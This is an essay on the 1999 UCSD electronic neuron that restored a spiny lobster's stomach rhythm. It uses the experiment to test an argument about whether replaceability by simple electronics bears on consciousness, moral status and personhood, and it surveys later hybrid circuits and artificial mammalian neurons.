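# Replacing neurons with electronics: what it shows about personhood and moral status

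## The argument from cheap parts, and the terms it uses

In 1999 a team at the University of California, San Diego built an electronic neuron, a circuit that produces the same voltage pattern as a living neuron and exchanges signals with living neurons, and connected it to the nerve cells that drive the stomach of a spiny lobster. The parts cost $7.50 at a Radio Shack store, UCSD (1999) announced, and when the researchers removed key living neurons and so upset the circuit's rhythm, the electronic neuron brought the rhythm back to normal. The result invites an argument:

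1. Simple electronics can replace part of this creature's nervous system without loss of function.
2. Whatever simple electronics can replace in this way is mere mechanism.
3. So the creature is not a person, or does not matter morally.

The argument belongs partly to the philosophy of mind, which studies what has experiences, and partly to ethics, which studies whose treatment matters. It applies beyond lobsters because neither premise mentions a species. If someone replaced a few neurons in a human brain with equally simple electronics, the same steps would lead to the same verdict on the human being, and anyone who rejects that verdict has to find the step that fails.

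Much of the argument's appeal comes from the low price, but that reflects only what a shop charged for components in 1999 and leaves out the two years the team spent working out what to build. The simplicity of the design is more relevant. According to UCSD, the researchers found that they had to control only three variables to capture a neuron's overall behaviour, whereas a detailed biological description involves hundreds. But this is simplicity in one cell, and inferring that an animal has no inner life requires a claim about the whole animal. *Arthropod non sentience*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes roughly that kind of claim. It rejects arguments that list features shrimps share with humans, such as integrating information, on the ground that the degree to which an animal has a feature also matters. Whether or not that view is right, replacing one stomach neuron is almost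 no evidence of how much information a lobster integrates.

"Mere mechanism" in step 2 could mean that the part works entirely by ordinary physical causes. Step 2 is then probably true, but most neuroscientists would say the same of every neuron in a human brain, so it doesn't distinguish lobsters from people. The phrase could also mean that the part has no experiences and contributes nothing to anyone else's. That reading would help with step 3, but showing that a part can be replaced doesn't establish it, because a device that does the same job as a neuron might also make the same contribution to experience. Whether it would depends on the disputed question of whether substrate, the material a system is made of, matters to experience. An experiment that records only a stomach rhythm cannot settle that question.

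### Four questions under one conclusion

The argument conflates four questions: whether the part is conscious, whether the whole creature is conscious, whether the creature is a moral patient, and whether it is a person. The answers to these questions differ more often than one might expect.

A creature is conscious if it has any experience, emotional or not, so that there is something it is like to be that creature. The neuroscientist Anil Seth writes in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that it probably feels like something to be a bat, but probably not to be a stone.

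Sentience is narrower than consciousness. It is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A chapter on bioethics titled *Moral Status* includes sensations such as nausea, emotions such as fear and moods such as irritability, and it counts a creature as sentient if it can have even one of these. A being that saw colours and heard sounds but was never pleased or troubled by anything would be conscious but not sentient. Muehlhauser (2017), in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, a survey for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considers a similar character called Phenumb, who has experiences but feels nothing when his desires succeed or fail. Seth avoids the word "sentience" because some people use it for mere responsiveness. That usage would make the word useless here, since all living cells respond to stimuli, including every cell in the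 lobster's stomach.

According to *Moral Status*, a being has moral status if and only if moral agents have obligations about how they treat it, and they have those obligations for that being's sake. Someone who smashes a car for no reason may wrong its owner, but they only damage the car. A moral patient is a being that has moral status, whether or not it is a person. An ordinary adult human is a moral patient and a rock presumably is not. Muehlhauser lists many doubtful cases between them, including lobsters and Venus flytraps. Philosophers also speak of degrees of moral status, so that a chimpanzee might have more of it than an oyster. The argument from cheap parts does not need degrees, because the stronger form of its conclusion is that the lobster has no moral status.

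A person is a being with capacities such as self-awareness, reasoning and a sense of its own future, and people commonly hold that persons have the fullest moral status. The idea goes back to John Locke, who described a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself" at different times and places. *Moral Status* builds on Locke and requires a narrative identity, which means that a person sees herself as having something like a life story, remembers episodes from it and plans for the rest. Ordinary humans past the toddler years meet this standard. Newborns do not, but hardly anyone thinks they lack moral status.

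The chapter uses a bird as its example of a moral patient that is not a person. Suppose someone beats a bird to death for no reason. The bird has no owner, so the act cannot be wrong because it damages property. Nobody else will ever find out, so it cannot be wrong because it upsets people who care about birds. The act is still cruel and wrong, and the chapter concludes that the best explanation is that it wrongs the bird. A reader could object that cruelty is wrong only because it makes the cruel person more callous. But it is then hard to explain why beating a bird would make someone more callous than beating a carpet would, unless something bad is happening to the bird.

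The "or" in step 3 joins two separate claims, that the lobster is not a person and that it does not matter morally. Almost nobody would have called a lobster a person in Locke's sense even before the San Diego experiment, so the experiment adds nothing to the first claim. The second claim does not follow from the first, as the bird shows. Some writers use "person" to mean any being with full moral status. In that sense, the first claim is already a moral one, and it needs a moral premise that neither step 1 nor step 2 contains.

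Inferring from part to whole is no safer. The human gut has its own large network of neurons, the enteric nervous system, which can coordinate digestion without its main connection to the brain. Muehlhauser lists it among his doubtful cases, so he does not take for granted that it lacks experiences. Suppose that it does lack them, and that an engineer could replace all of it with electronics. The human whose gut it was would be as conscious as before, and as much a person. The same goes for a single neuron, even one in the brain. Few people think that one neuron has experiences by itself, but nobody infers from this that brains have none.

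Some of the first readers of the lobster news faced the same problem of reasoning from part to whole, but they started from the opposite interpretation. Yudkowsky (1999), in *>H/TECH*, a mailing-list post, reacted with half-joking alarm that the researchers were "doing a Moravec Transfer on the lobster". In the roboticist Hans Moravec's thought experiment, a surgeon moves a person's mind from brain to computer, one clump of neurons at a time. Yudkowsky's post thus treated the lobster's mind as on its way into a machine, though the same experiment suggests to another reader that the lobster never had a mind. Within hours, Jim Fehlinger (1999) replied that the cluster of stomach cells did not seem to be attached to a lobster any longer. Yudkowsky (1999), in a further reply, agreed that this was probably right and withdrew his alarm, and Anders Sandberg (1999), in the same thread, wrote that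 the cluster had been taken out of the animal. These are passing remarks on a mailing list, and the laboratory's own papers are better evidence on the set-up. But Fehlinger's objection applies equally to both interpretations, because a circuit in a dish, apart from the brain, is a poor guide to whether the lobster had a mind to lose or to transfer.

### What a neuron does

The scope of step 1 depends on what counts as a neuron's function. A neuron is a cell that responds to particular stimuli and passes the response on in an orderly form. According to *Neural Organization*, a Virginia Tech lecture sheet, dendrites receive and combine signals, the axon transmits the result, and the synapse, the junction with the next cell, modifies the signal as it crosses.

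Neurons signal electrically. The inside of a resting neuron is 50 to 90 thousandths of a volt below the outside, because the neuron keeps charged atoms (ions) at different concentrations on the two sides of its membrane. Incoming signals push this voltage up or down. If it rises past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, positive ions rush in, and the voltage shoots up and falls back within a few thousandths of a second. This is a spike, and it travels along the axon. In the lobster's stomach neurons, the voltage also rises and falls in a slower rhythm, with bursts of spikes when it is high. An electronic neuron has to produce both the spikes and the slower rhythm to work in their circuit.

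At most synapses, an arriving spike causes the axon to release a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and opens channels in the next cell. This can excite that cell, bringing it closer to a spike, or inhibit it. At other synapses, current flows directly from one cell to the other through channels that join them. Electronics can imitate either kind of synapse by passing a suitable current into the receiving cell, because both kinds change that cell's voltage through a current across its membrane.

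Chemical modulation is harder to imitate. Chemicals called neuromodulators change how a neuron responds, for instance by shifting its threshold, and so can alter a whole circuit's rhythm without changing its wiring. The lobster's stomach circuit is a standard system for studying this. BrainFacts' *The Rhythm of Lobster Season* describes the work of neuroscientist Eve Marder, who showed that transmitters such as glutamate and acetylcholine can excite or inhibit the circuit depending on the context, and that neuromodulators make it more or less sensitive over time. A device that cannot detect these chemicals might closely match a living neuron under one set of conditions but respond differently when the chemistry changed.

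"Without loss of function" can therefore mean just that the circuit's rhythm returns during a recording session. It can also make the much stronger claim that the device responds as the cell would to every input, including chemical ones, for as long as the animal lives. The evidence from San Diego supports the weaker claim. Step 2 sounds plausible mainly under the stronger one, because a device that reproduces one aspect of a cell's behaviour gives little reason to think that the rest of the cell does nothing.

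### Replacing, bypassing and adding

Reports about electronics and nerve cells often use "replace" for three different procedures. Replacing a part means removing or silencing it and substituting a device that takes the same inputs and supplies the same outputs. Bypassing a part means sending a signal around it or overriding its output, and the part itself may stay in place. Adding a device means connecting it to a circuit that still has all its own cells.

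In Moravec's story, the surgeon first bypasses a clump of neurons and later replaces it. As The New Atlantis relates it, the surgeon's machine at one stage overrides the clump's output with the output of a simulation, while the rest of the brain carries on as usual. The neurons are still in the skull at that stage, and the simulation replaces them only when the surgeon takes them out. If the bypassed neurons are alive and still active, whatever they contributed to the patient's experience may continue, so the patient's report that nothing has changed is weak evidence that the simulation contributes anything to that experience.

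In the lobster work, the researchers describe removing neurons and restoring the rhythm with an electronic one, which is a replacement. Adding an electronic neuron to an intact group would support a weaker conclusion. It would show that living cells can exchange signals with the device and keep their rhythm, which they might do even if the device contributed very little. A successful replacement shows that the device can do the missing cell's job, as far as the experimenters measured that job. Neither result shows what would happen if every cell in the circuit were electronic. UCSD described replacing them all, one neuron at a time, as the team's next step. Even complete success would have produced an electronic stomach circuit, and the test would not have involved the lobster's brain.

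Evidence about the argument comes from laboratory circuits of this kind, from patients who have implants or lack brain tissue, and from research on what lobsters can feel. Some steps of the argument cannot be tested by any recording, and for those the relevant sources are thought experiments about replacing a whole brain, theories of consciousness, surveys of what people believe and accounts of moral status. For animals, *Moral Status* sorts the evidence into behaviour, anatomy and the evolutionary purpose a mental state might serve, and reasons by analogy from human beings. For example, fish with an irritant on their lips behave as if in pain, and do so less after morphine. Muehlhauser reports extreme disagreement among experts about which types of evidence are most informative, and writes that, apart from human self-report, researchers barely know which types are relevant. Self-report is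 available from most patients with implants but not from lobsters.

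## The lobster experiment: a stomach neuron replaced by a circuit

The San Diego team worked on the pyloric circuit of the California spiny lobster, a group of 14 neurons that controls the muscles that move shredded food out of the stomach. The circuit lies in the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons separate from the brain. A second circuit in the same cluster moves the teeth inside the stomach. In a crab with a very similar ganglion, the pyloric rhythm repeats about once a second and the chewing rhythm every 6 to 10 seconds, according to *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated*.

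Both circuits are central pattern generators, meaning they produce a rhythm without rhythmic input. They can keep doing so after a physiologist removes the ganglion from the animal. Their cells are large, few and individually recognisable, so a researcher can put an electrode into a known neuron and find the same neuron in the next lobster.

*A Modeling Approach on Why Simple Central Pattern Generators Are Built of Irregular Neurons* describes the pyloric cycle in this species, in which three groups of cells fire in a fixed order. The lateral pyloric (LP) and inferior cardiac neurons fire first, followed by the ventricular dilator and eight pyloric (PY) neurons. The anterior burster (AB) and two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons then fire together and reset the cycle. These last three cells are the circuit's pacemaker. AB produces bursts by itself, and electrical synapses join it to the two PD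 neurons, so the slow voltage waves of all three rise and fall together. The chemical synapses within the circuit are all inhibitory. The pacemaker cells inhibit the other cells while they are active, and when their burst ends, the others recover at different speeds and fire in turn.

Individually, the cells are much less orderly. *Small Networks of Biological and Electronic Neurons* (Abarbanel, 2000), a talk by the physicist who led the team, describes them as chaotic oscillators that produce a regular output only by working together. "Chaotic" here means that each cell follows fixed rules, but tiny differences in its present state grow so quickly that its bursts never repeat exactly. The fault that the team created and then repaired was a lapse into this kind of irregularity.

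### Removing the pacemaker cell

Szucs, Varona and colleagues published the experiment in NeuroReport in 2000, in *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms*. Members of the team also described it elsewhere, and their accounts differ on how much of the circuit took part. UCSD announced that the electronic neuron had joined a group of 14 living ones and that the entire network had returned to normal. Pinto, Varona and colleagues, in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, a follow-up paper from the same laboratory, describe a smaller circuit in which the electronic neuron took the place of AB in its interaction with an isolated pair of PD neurons. This hybrid circuit, a working network of living and electronic neurons, had three members. The technical account is the better guide, and it also makes clear that the team had replaced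 the neuron that normally sets the pace.

The experiment took place in the spring of 1999. *Physics and Medicine* (Abarbanel and Selverston, 2000), an article in the American Physical Society's newspaper, describes how the researchers deliberately damaged a key neuron and watched what the intact ones did without it. Those cells kept oscillating, but quite irregularly, and produced signals that stomach muscles could not have used. The researchers then connected the electronic neuron in place of the damaged cell, and its interaction with the living cells restored the natural activity.

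The connection imitated an electrical synapse, so the living and electronic neurons continuously influenced each other. Pinto and colleagues describe the set-up for a later experiment and refer readers to the NeuroReport paper for more detail, so the first set-up was presumably much the same. They inserted two fine glass electrodes into the body of a PD neuron, one to read its voltage and the other to inject current. A separate circuit compared the living neuron's voltage with the electronic neuron's, then passed a current proportional to the difference into one and an equal and opposite current into the other.

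In the later experiment, the researchers left AB in place and connected an electronic neuron to one of the two PD cells. They used a drug, picrotoxin, to block the chemical synapses through which the rest of the circuit reaches these cells. With the artificial synapse switched off, the electronic and living neurons burst independently. When the researchers switched it on, the two burst together, although their individual spikes did not line up. When they reversed the sign of the coupling, which no natural electrical synapse does, the two neurons took turns bursting. All three pacemaker cells were still there, so the device added to the circuit rather than replacing a cell. The experiment shows that the living cells respond to the device in an orderly way, but the evidence that the device can do a missing cell's work comes from the first experiment.

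Pinto and colleagues removed the ganglion from the lobster, pinned it out in a dish lined with silicone rubber and filled with lobster saline, and cut the nerve that brings it activating signals from other ganglia. No lobster was eating during the experiment. They recorded the voltages of cells, and their description doesn't mention any muscle. Abarbanel told the press, "We've created lobster 'epilepsy' and then cured it", but this was a figure of speech, because no animal had a seizure or recovered from one. The project used dozens of lobsters, which UCSD says the team bought from a local fisherman.

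The description of the dish also confirms Fehlinger's guess on the mailing list. The release Yudkowsky copied into his first post didn't mention a dish, but did mention a plan to replace the remaining neurons gradually, which sounds much like what Moravec's surgeon does.

### Four equations

Standard models of a neuron, following the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, describe each type of ion channel in the membrane separately. The San Diego team wanted a simpler model, so they first asked how simple the cell's behaviour was. They recorded the voltage of isolated neurons and estimated its degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to predict how the voltage will change. Pinto and colleagues put the number at three to five. For the LP neuron, *Reliable circuits from irregular neurons* (2000) gives four or five.

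They then adapted a model by J. L. Hindmarsh and R. M. Rose that replaces the detailed channel descriptions with short polynomials, and they estimated the coefficients from the currents and voltages of the living cells. The full version has four equations:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ay + bx^2 - cx^3 - dz + I$$

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = e - fx^2 - y - gw$$

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \mu\,(-z + S(x + h))$$

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \nu\,(-kw + r(y + l))$$

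*x* is the voltage across the membrane, *y* stands for the fast currents that shape each spike, and *z* is a slow current. *w* stands for an even slower process, such as the movement of calcium between stores inside the cell and the surrounding fluid. *I* is a steady input current that the experimenter sets, and the remaining letters are constants.

The slow current *z* breaks a stream of spikes into separate bursts. During a burst the voltage *x* is high on average, so *z* rises, as the third equation describes. In the first equation *z* has a minus sign, so as it grows it pulls the voltage down until the spikes stop. With the voltage low, *z* falls until the cell can start another burst.

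The published constants determine how slow this is. If *x* stayed fixed, *z* would approach *S*(*x* + *h*) exponentially with a time constant of 1/μ, which is about 465 time units for the value Pinto and colleagues used, μ = 0.00215. The time constant for *w*, in the fourth equation, is 1/(ν*k*), or about 1,160 units with ν = 0.0009 and *k* = 0.9573. The time constant for *y* is 1, so *z* responds hundreds of times more slowly than *y*, and *w* responds about two and a half times more slowly than *z*. These units are not seconds. The builders chose the circuit's components so that its bursts matched the timing of the living cells' bursts.

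The first experiments, including the replacement of AB, used only the first three equations, without the *w* term. Their variables are the "three variables" in the press release. These equations could already produce several kinds of bursting, as well as chaos. The team added the fourth equation because detailed models had needed slow calcium dynamics to fully reproduce the irregular firing of real cells. With it, the model behaved chaotically over a much wider range of settings.

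Chaos also limits how closely an electronic neuron's firing can match a living one's. For the three-equation model, Pinto and colleagues calculated that small differences grow at a rate of 0.010 per time unit, so they double about every 69 units. For the four-equation model, the rate is 0.004 and the differences double about every 173 units. Even a perfect copy of a cell, started in a very slightly different state, would soon fire at different moments from the original. An electronic neuron can produce bursts similar in length, shape and variability to a living neuron's, but it cannot reproduce a long recording spike for spike.

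Connecting two electronic neurons and checking whether the pair behaves like two living ones is a better test than comparing single cells. Pinto and colleagues joined two electronic neurons with an electrical synapse and varied its strength from −1 to 1. At each setting they let the pair settle for at least 40 seconds, then recorded for 20 seconds. With weak positive coupling, the two neurons fired almost independently. Between 0.3 and 0.8, their bursts became regular and synchronised. Above 0.8, the bursts became irregular again but were fully synchronised. With negative coupling, the neurons alternated. The same laboratory had earlier run a similar experiment with two living neurons. Pinto and colleagues call the agreement excellent but qualitative, because the laboratory had been able to test the living pair at far fewer settings.

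They had much less evidence about chemical synapses. The closest living comparison was one pair of neurons, studied at four strengths, and it showed only one of the patterns that the electronic pair had produced. This gap matters because inhibitory chemical synapses make up much of the pyloric circuit.

### Components and cost

The device solves the equations with voltages instead of numbers. According to Pinto and colleagues, it contains four integrators, two multipliers, two adders and two inverters. An integrator is a circuit whose output accumulates its input over time, so feeding it the right-hand side of an equation yields the variable on the left. The multipliers produce *x*² and *x*³, the only terms that scaling and adding cannot supply. Operational amplifiers, the general-purpose chips of analogue electronics, handled everything else. Disconnecting one wire turned the four-equation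 neuron into the three-equation one.

The components were accurate only to about 5 per cent, so no two of these electronic neurons had exactly the same constants. This did no evident harm, perhaps because living neurons of the same type vary too. The builders also gave each device an adjustable amplifier that could stretch, shrink or shift its output until the waveform closely resembled that of the cell it was to work with. The resemblance therefore depended partly on the experimenter's adjustments for each cell. This is reasonable laboratory practice, but it makes the electronic neuron less of a ready-made replacement than the news reports suggested.

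The $7.50 did not cover the electrodes or the work of Alexander Volkovskii, the team member who designed and built the circuit. According to Abarbanel and Selverston, the electronic neuron reproduced the electrical activity of the cell body, and other circuits represented the connections between neurons. A living AB neuron also has branches that carry signals and release a transmitter, but in the arrangement with the two PD cells, the electronic neuron restored the bursts without them.

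Pinto and colleagues chose such a crude design because, they argue, the right complexity for a model neuron depends on the function one wants to represent. They wanted to reproduce the rhythm, and analogue parts could do that in real time. A digital version would have been slow, because it has to follow very fast and very slow processes at once, and it would have needed converters to communicate with a living cell. The circuit's low price therefore reflects this narrow aim more than any discovery that neurons are simple.

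### Was it the first?

UCSD billed the work as the first time artificial and biological neurons had functioned together in a network. That was wrong, and the researchers' own follow-up paper lists several predecessors.

*Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*, a 1993 paper by Renaud-LeMasson, LeMasson and colleagues, had described an artificial neuron connected to the living ganglion of the same lobster species. The artificial neuron was a program that modeled the LP cell in detail and ran in real time on a signal-processing board inside a Macintosh computer. The model and its synapses required 10 to 15 differential equations, which the board advanced in steps of 0.7 milliseconds. The hardware could handle one model neuron and at most two living ones.

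Their method is called dynamic clamp. At each step, the computer reads the living cell's voltage, calculates the current a real synapse or ion channel would pass at that voltage, and injects it. The current depends on the gap between the cell's voltage and the synapse's reversal voltage, at which no current would flow. For example, an inhibitory synapse with a conductance of 100 nanosiemens and a reversal voltage of −80 millivolts draws 3 nanoamperes out of a receiving cell at −50 millivolts, but only 1 nanoampere at −70 millivolts. A device that injected the same current at every voltage would not reproduce this difference.

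Renaud-LeMasson and colleagues linked the model to a living PD neuron with inhibitory synapses in both directions, and adjusted it until it fired at the same point in the cycle as the animal's own LP neuron. When they increased one of the model's membrane currents, the model fired more spikes per burst, the next PD burst came later, and the whole cycle lengthened. The living LP neuron was still active in the recording, so the model was again added to the circuit rather than replacing a cell. Pinto and colleagues report that the same research group later substituted its digital neuron for an LP, a PD or a PY cell, and that many aspects of the pyloric rhythm persisted.

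The San Diego claim also fails if it was meant to cover only physical circuits and not computer programs. Laflaquiere, Le Masson and colleagues (1997), in *Analog circuits emulating biological neurons in real-time experiments*, had already used analogue electronics to model a neuron of the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion and connected it by artificial synapses to living cells from that ganglion. Even earlier, Yarom (1991), in *Rhythmogenesis in a hybrid system*, had linked four electronic oscillators to a neuron in a slice of brain tissue. Pinto and colleagues write that the living cell in Yarom's experiment sent nothing back to the electronics, but Yarom's abstract describes the connection as reciprocal, and he is the better source on his own set-up.

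The San Diego team could fairly claim simplicity, since a few equations and a handful of general-purpose chips did a job for which others had used far more detailed models. That simplicity supports the first step of the argument from cheap parts, but it also counts against the argument. If a detailed model and a crude one can both keep the rhythm going, the rhythm reveals little about what is happening inside the cell. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004) supports the same point on a much larger scale. It simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell pyloric circuit and found that widely different cell properties and synapse strengths could produce virtually indistinguishable activity.

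### Later hybrids, and the other thirteen neurons

Hybrid circuits have since become a routine tool, mostly for finding out what a particular membrane current or synapse does. The physiologist Thomas Graham Brown proposed the idea of the half-centre oscillator, in which two cells inhibit each other and take turns firing. According to the review *Thomas Graham Brown*, early dynamic-clamp work made one from two stomach neurons that had no such circuit of their own. Both neurons were alive, while the synapses and one added membrane current were artificial.

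The medicinal leech has a natural circuit of this type, which times its heartbeat. Sorensen, Cymbalyuk and Calabrese (2004), in *Using a hybrid neural system to reveal regulation of neuronal network activity*, connected one of its living neurons and a silicon model by inhibitory synapses and obtained a rhythm similar to the natural one. They then varied a current that flows into the cell when it is inhibited and helps it recover. The amount and speed of this current determined how long a neuron stayed silent in each cycle, which affected the period of the rhythm and the balance between the two sides. Changing the current in the model had much the same effect as a similar change in the living cell, and they concluded that the model was "an effective replacement" for the neuron. This is better evidence than a restored rhythm alone, because the model also behaved correctly when conditions changed,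 though they tested this with only one current.

In *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) coupled four types of living stomatogastric neuron, in turn, to the same model neuron. They wanted to see how far adjusting synapses and membrane currents could bring the different cells to the same target activity. Where such adjustments succeed, a circuit's good performance depends partly on its tuning, so a poor substitute for a neuron may perform well because someone has set the synapses to suit it.

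The San Diego team seems never to have reported carrying out its plan to replace the whole circuit, neuron by neuron. Abarbanel and Selverston write that "we can simulate and even replicate the entire network in simple electrical circuitry", but they present this as something their analysis made possible and describe no such network. *A network of electronic neural oscillators reproduces the dynamics of the periodically forced pyloric pacemaker group* is probably the closest published step. It describes three connected electronic neurons of the Hindmarsh–Rose kind and compares them with the three-cell pacemaker. The electronic neurons produced realistic synchronised bursts, and the researchers also tested them by injecting a rhythmic current into one of the three. But this network was separate from the living one and did not replace a lobster's cells one at a time, and eleven of the circuit's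 fourteen neurons had no electronic counterpart.

### Beyond one rhythm in a dish

In the pyloric circuit, AB keeps the two PD neurons in time and also inhibits nearly all the other cells. It inhibits them with glutamate, which acts faster than the acetylcholine that the PD neurons release. More than fifteen modulatory chemicals reach the ganglion from nerve endings, and others arrive in the blood. Dopamine, for example, excites AB and inhibits the PD neurons, so the faster inhibition dominates and the form of the rhythm changes. The electronic neuron has no dopamine receptor, so it would not make this change itself. An experimenter who knew the right settings could imitate the effect by altering *I*, μ or ν, but the experiment with the isolated PD pair did not require this.

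Two circuits with the same rhythm can also respond differently when conditions change. *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation and modulation* examines pairs of neurons that inhibit each other. In some pairs, the silent cell overcomes the inhibition and starts firing. In others, the active cell stops firing, which frees its partner to fire. Both mechanisms produce alternating bursts, but they differ in how well they withstand disturbances and modulators. Testing an electronic neuron under a single set of conditions therefore cannot show whether it has the right mechanism or only the right output.

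Living neurons also adjust themselves over hours and days. Prinz and Marder, in *Coupling a model neuron to a rhythmic biological circuit*, attached an extra model neuron to the lobster's pyloric circuit and thereby slowed its rhythm. Over the following hours the living part of the circuit sped up again. The spiny lobster's circuit can recover from worse than that. According to *Long-Term Neuromodulatory Regulation of a Motor Pattern–Generating Network* (2002), cutting the nerve that supplies modulators stops the pyloric neurons from bursting, but a ganglion kept in culture afterwards regains its rhythm without them. (Pinto and colleagues still recorded bursts after cutting the same nerve, so the silence is evidently not immediate or complete in every preparation.)

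The electronic neuron has no equivalent of this. Its constants stay where the builder sets them, and its four equations include no way to learn from past activity, repair itself or retune its currents when its neighbours change. In a hybrid circuit that lasted for weeks, the living cells would have to make all the adjustments. It is an open experimental question whether they could do so for one electronic neighbour, or for ten, and carrying out the plan to replace the whole circuit would have been a good way to study it.

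The researchers had cut the ganglion off from the brain and the rest of the nervous system before they attached any electronics, so the recordings would have looked the same whether or not lobsters feel anything.

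## How closely electronics can match mammalian neurons

The lobster's stomach neurons were unusually easy to match with electronics because the San Diego team could connect the electronic neuron to its neighbours at the cell body and judged it by a single rhythm. A pyramidal cell, the main excitatory neuron of the mammalian cortex, is harder to match. It receives thousands of synapses across its branching dendrites, and the effect of each input depends on where it arrives and which other inputs have just arrived nearby. Three or four variables might be far too few to model such a cell.

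### The complexity of one cortical neuron

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained artificial neural networks to imitate a pyramidal cell, reasoning that a more complex cell needs a larger network. An artificial neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up weighted inputs and passes on a result, and training adjusts the weights until the network's output is right.

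The network imitated a simulated cell, an existing model of a layer 5 neuron from a rat's touch cortex, with 12 ion channels in each small stretch of dendrite. The simulated cell received random spikes, up to the number that would come from 8,000 excitatory synapses each delivering one spike a second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses each delivering four. The network received the same spikes and had to predict, for every millisecond, whether the cell would fire and the voltage at its cell body.

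A network with just one unit between input and output could reproduce the integrate-and-fire neuron, a textbook model that sums its inputs, leaks charge and fires at a threshold. Reproducing the pyramidal cell took seven layers of 128 channels each. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers.

Most of this depth came from NMDA receptors. These respond to the transmitter glutamate, but the current they pass also depends on the local voltage, and so on activity at neighbouring synapses. The current lasts for tens of milliseconds, so inputs that arrive at different moments can combine. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation and left only a faster type of excitatory receptor, a network with a single hidden layer matched the cell equally well. A network with only four hidden units could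 match one dendritic branch with nine NMDA synapses, so the depth seems to arise when many such branches work together.

The fit was close but not exact. The seven-layer network accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variance in the voltage. The researchers chose a threshold at which the network wrongly predicted a spike in 0.2 per cent of the milliseconds without one. Since the cell fired about once a second, the network produced roughly two false alarms for every real spike, although some of them may have been real spikes predicted a millisecond early or late.

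Beniaguev and colleagues call their measure an upper bound, because a much smaller network that their training failed to find might do as well. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes such a network, which imitates the same simulated cell with about 8,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about 10 million in the earlier network. The new model keeps internal quantities that decay slowly, as voltage and calcium concentration do in a living cell. The earlier network had no such memory and computed each prediction afresh from a window of recent input, which is probably why it needed so many layers.

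An accurate match took 10 to 20 of these slowly decaying quantities, which is the fairest figure to compare with the three or four variables of the lobster's electronic neuron. By that measure, the cortical cell is only a few times more complex. The inputs differ more. The electronic neuron had only an electrical link to the living pacemaker cells, while the simulated cortical cell received 1,278 separate streams of spikes. Spieler and colleagues also found that the step combining these streams had to be highly nonlinear, meaning the effect of several inputs together differed from the sum of their separate effects.

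A modern chip can easily store 8,000 numbers, so this kind of complexity doesn't prevent electronics from matching a cortical neuron. But it does make it harder to call a mammal's neurons "simple", as the argument from cheap parts does. The true number may also be higher than 8,000, because the simulated cell, unlike a living one, had fixed synapses and no neuromodulators.

### Artificial neurons since 2019

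In *Optimal solid state neurons*, Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019) designed a transistor circuit that behaves like an ion channel, derived its equations and combined several such channels into an artificial neuron. They then injected complicated currents into two living mammalian neurons, one from a rat's hippocampus and one from the part of the brain stem that controls breathing, and recorded the responses. A fitting procedure adjusted the equations until they reproduced a little under a second of each recording. The hippocampal cell required eight equations. The researchers then used the fitted equations to predict how each cell would respond to currents not used in the fitting.

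Across 60 patterns of current, the predicted and recorded voltages showed 94 to 97 per cent agreement. The timing of individual spikes agreed much less well. It was measured with a coincidence score, where 100 per cent means that every spike matches and zero means no better than chance. The published examples scored 29 and 43 per cent for the hippocampal cell, and 56 and 71 per cent for the respiratory one.

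Both results can be true because spikes are brief. The agreement figure is one minus the root-mean-square error, as a fraction of the full voltage swing. A two-second prediction that was perfect except for 7 milliseconds with an error as large as the full swing would still score 94 per cent, though 7 milliseconds is long enough to miss several spikes. A perfect score is not a realistic standard, since random fluctuations shift a living neuron's spikes from one trial to the next. Still, the claim by Abu-Hassan and colleagues that their neurons respond "nearly identically" to biological ones holds better for voltage than for spike timing, and neurons signal to other cells mainly through spikes.

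Their circuit operates between 0 and 1.8 volts, while the voltage of a standard model neuron spans about 0.145 volts, so any link to living cells would have to rescale the signals. The respiratory version used 139 billionths of a watt when firing 240 times a second, or 579 trillionths of a joule per spike. At that rate, 86 billion such devices, roughly one for each neuron in a human brain, would draw about 12 kilowatts, while the brain itself uses about 20 watts. But the designers had not optimised the circuit for low power, and most cortical neurons fire far less often.

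The more serious omission is active dendrites. The researchers injected all their current into the cell body and treated the dendrites as passive cables, which leaves out the dendritic activity that made the simulated cortical cell so hard to imitate. They write that a second compartment would have to represent active dendrites. They also tested the predictions against recordings, not by connecting a circuit to living cells.

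Gerasimova, Beltyukova and colleagues (2023), in *Living-Neuron-Based Autogenerator*, used a much cruder electronic neuron but did connect it to living tissue. The circuit has two variables and sends pulses of 1.5 to 4 volts through a steel electrode into a slice of mouse hippocampus. A glass electrode picks up the combined voltage of many nearby cells and feeds it back to the circuit. The circuit started just short of continuous firing. Signals from the slice pushed it over the threshold, and its spikes then synchronised with those of the tissue. The circuit was added to the slice and did not replace any of its neurons. Synchrony is also weak evidence that the circuit resembles a neuron, because a strong enough pulse can pace healthy tissue whatever its source.

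*Constructing artificial neurons with functional parameters comprehensively matching biological values* (2025), by lead author Shuai Fu and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, describes an artificial neuron with signal voltage and energy use close to those of living neurons. Its spikes are around a tenth of a volt. In earlier artificial neurons, both signals and energy use were typically about ten times too large. According to UMass Amherst, the device builds on the team's earlier work with protein nanowires, which they make using electricity-generating bacteria. Its firing also changes in response to chemicals in the surrounding fluid, and the team connected it to living cells in real time.

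The chemical response is an advance on the lobster's electronic neuron, which had no receptors. But a living neuron has many kinds of receptor, which can increase or decrease its firing. Responding to a living cell's signals is also easier than replacing a missing neuron in a circuit.

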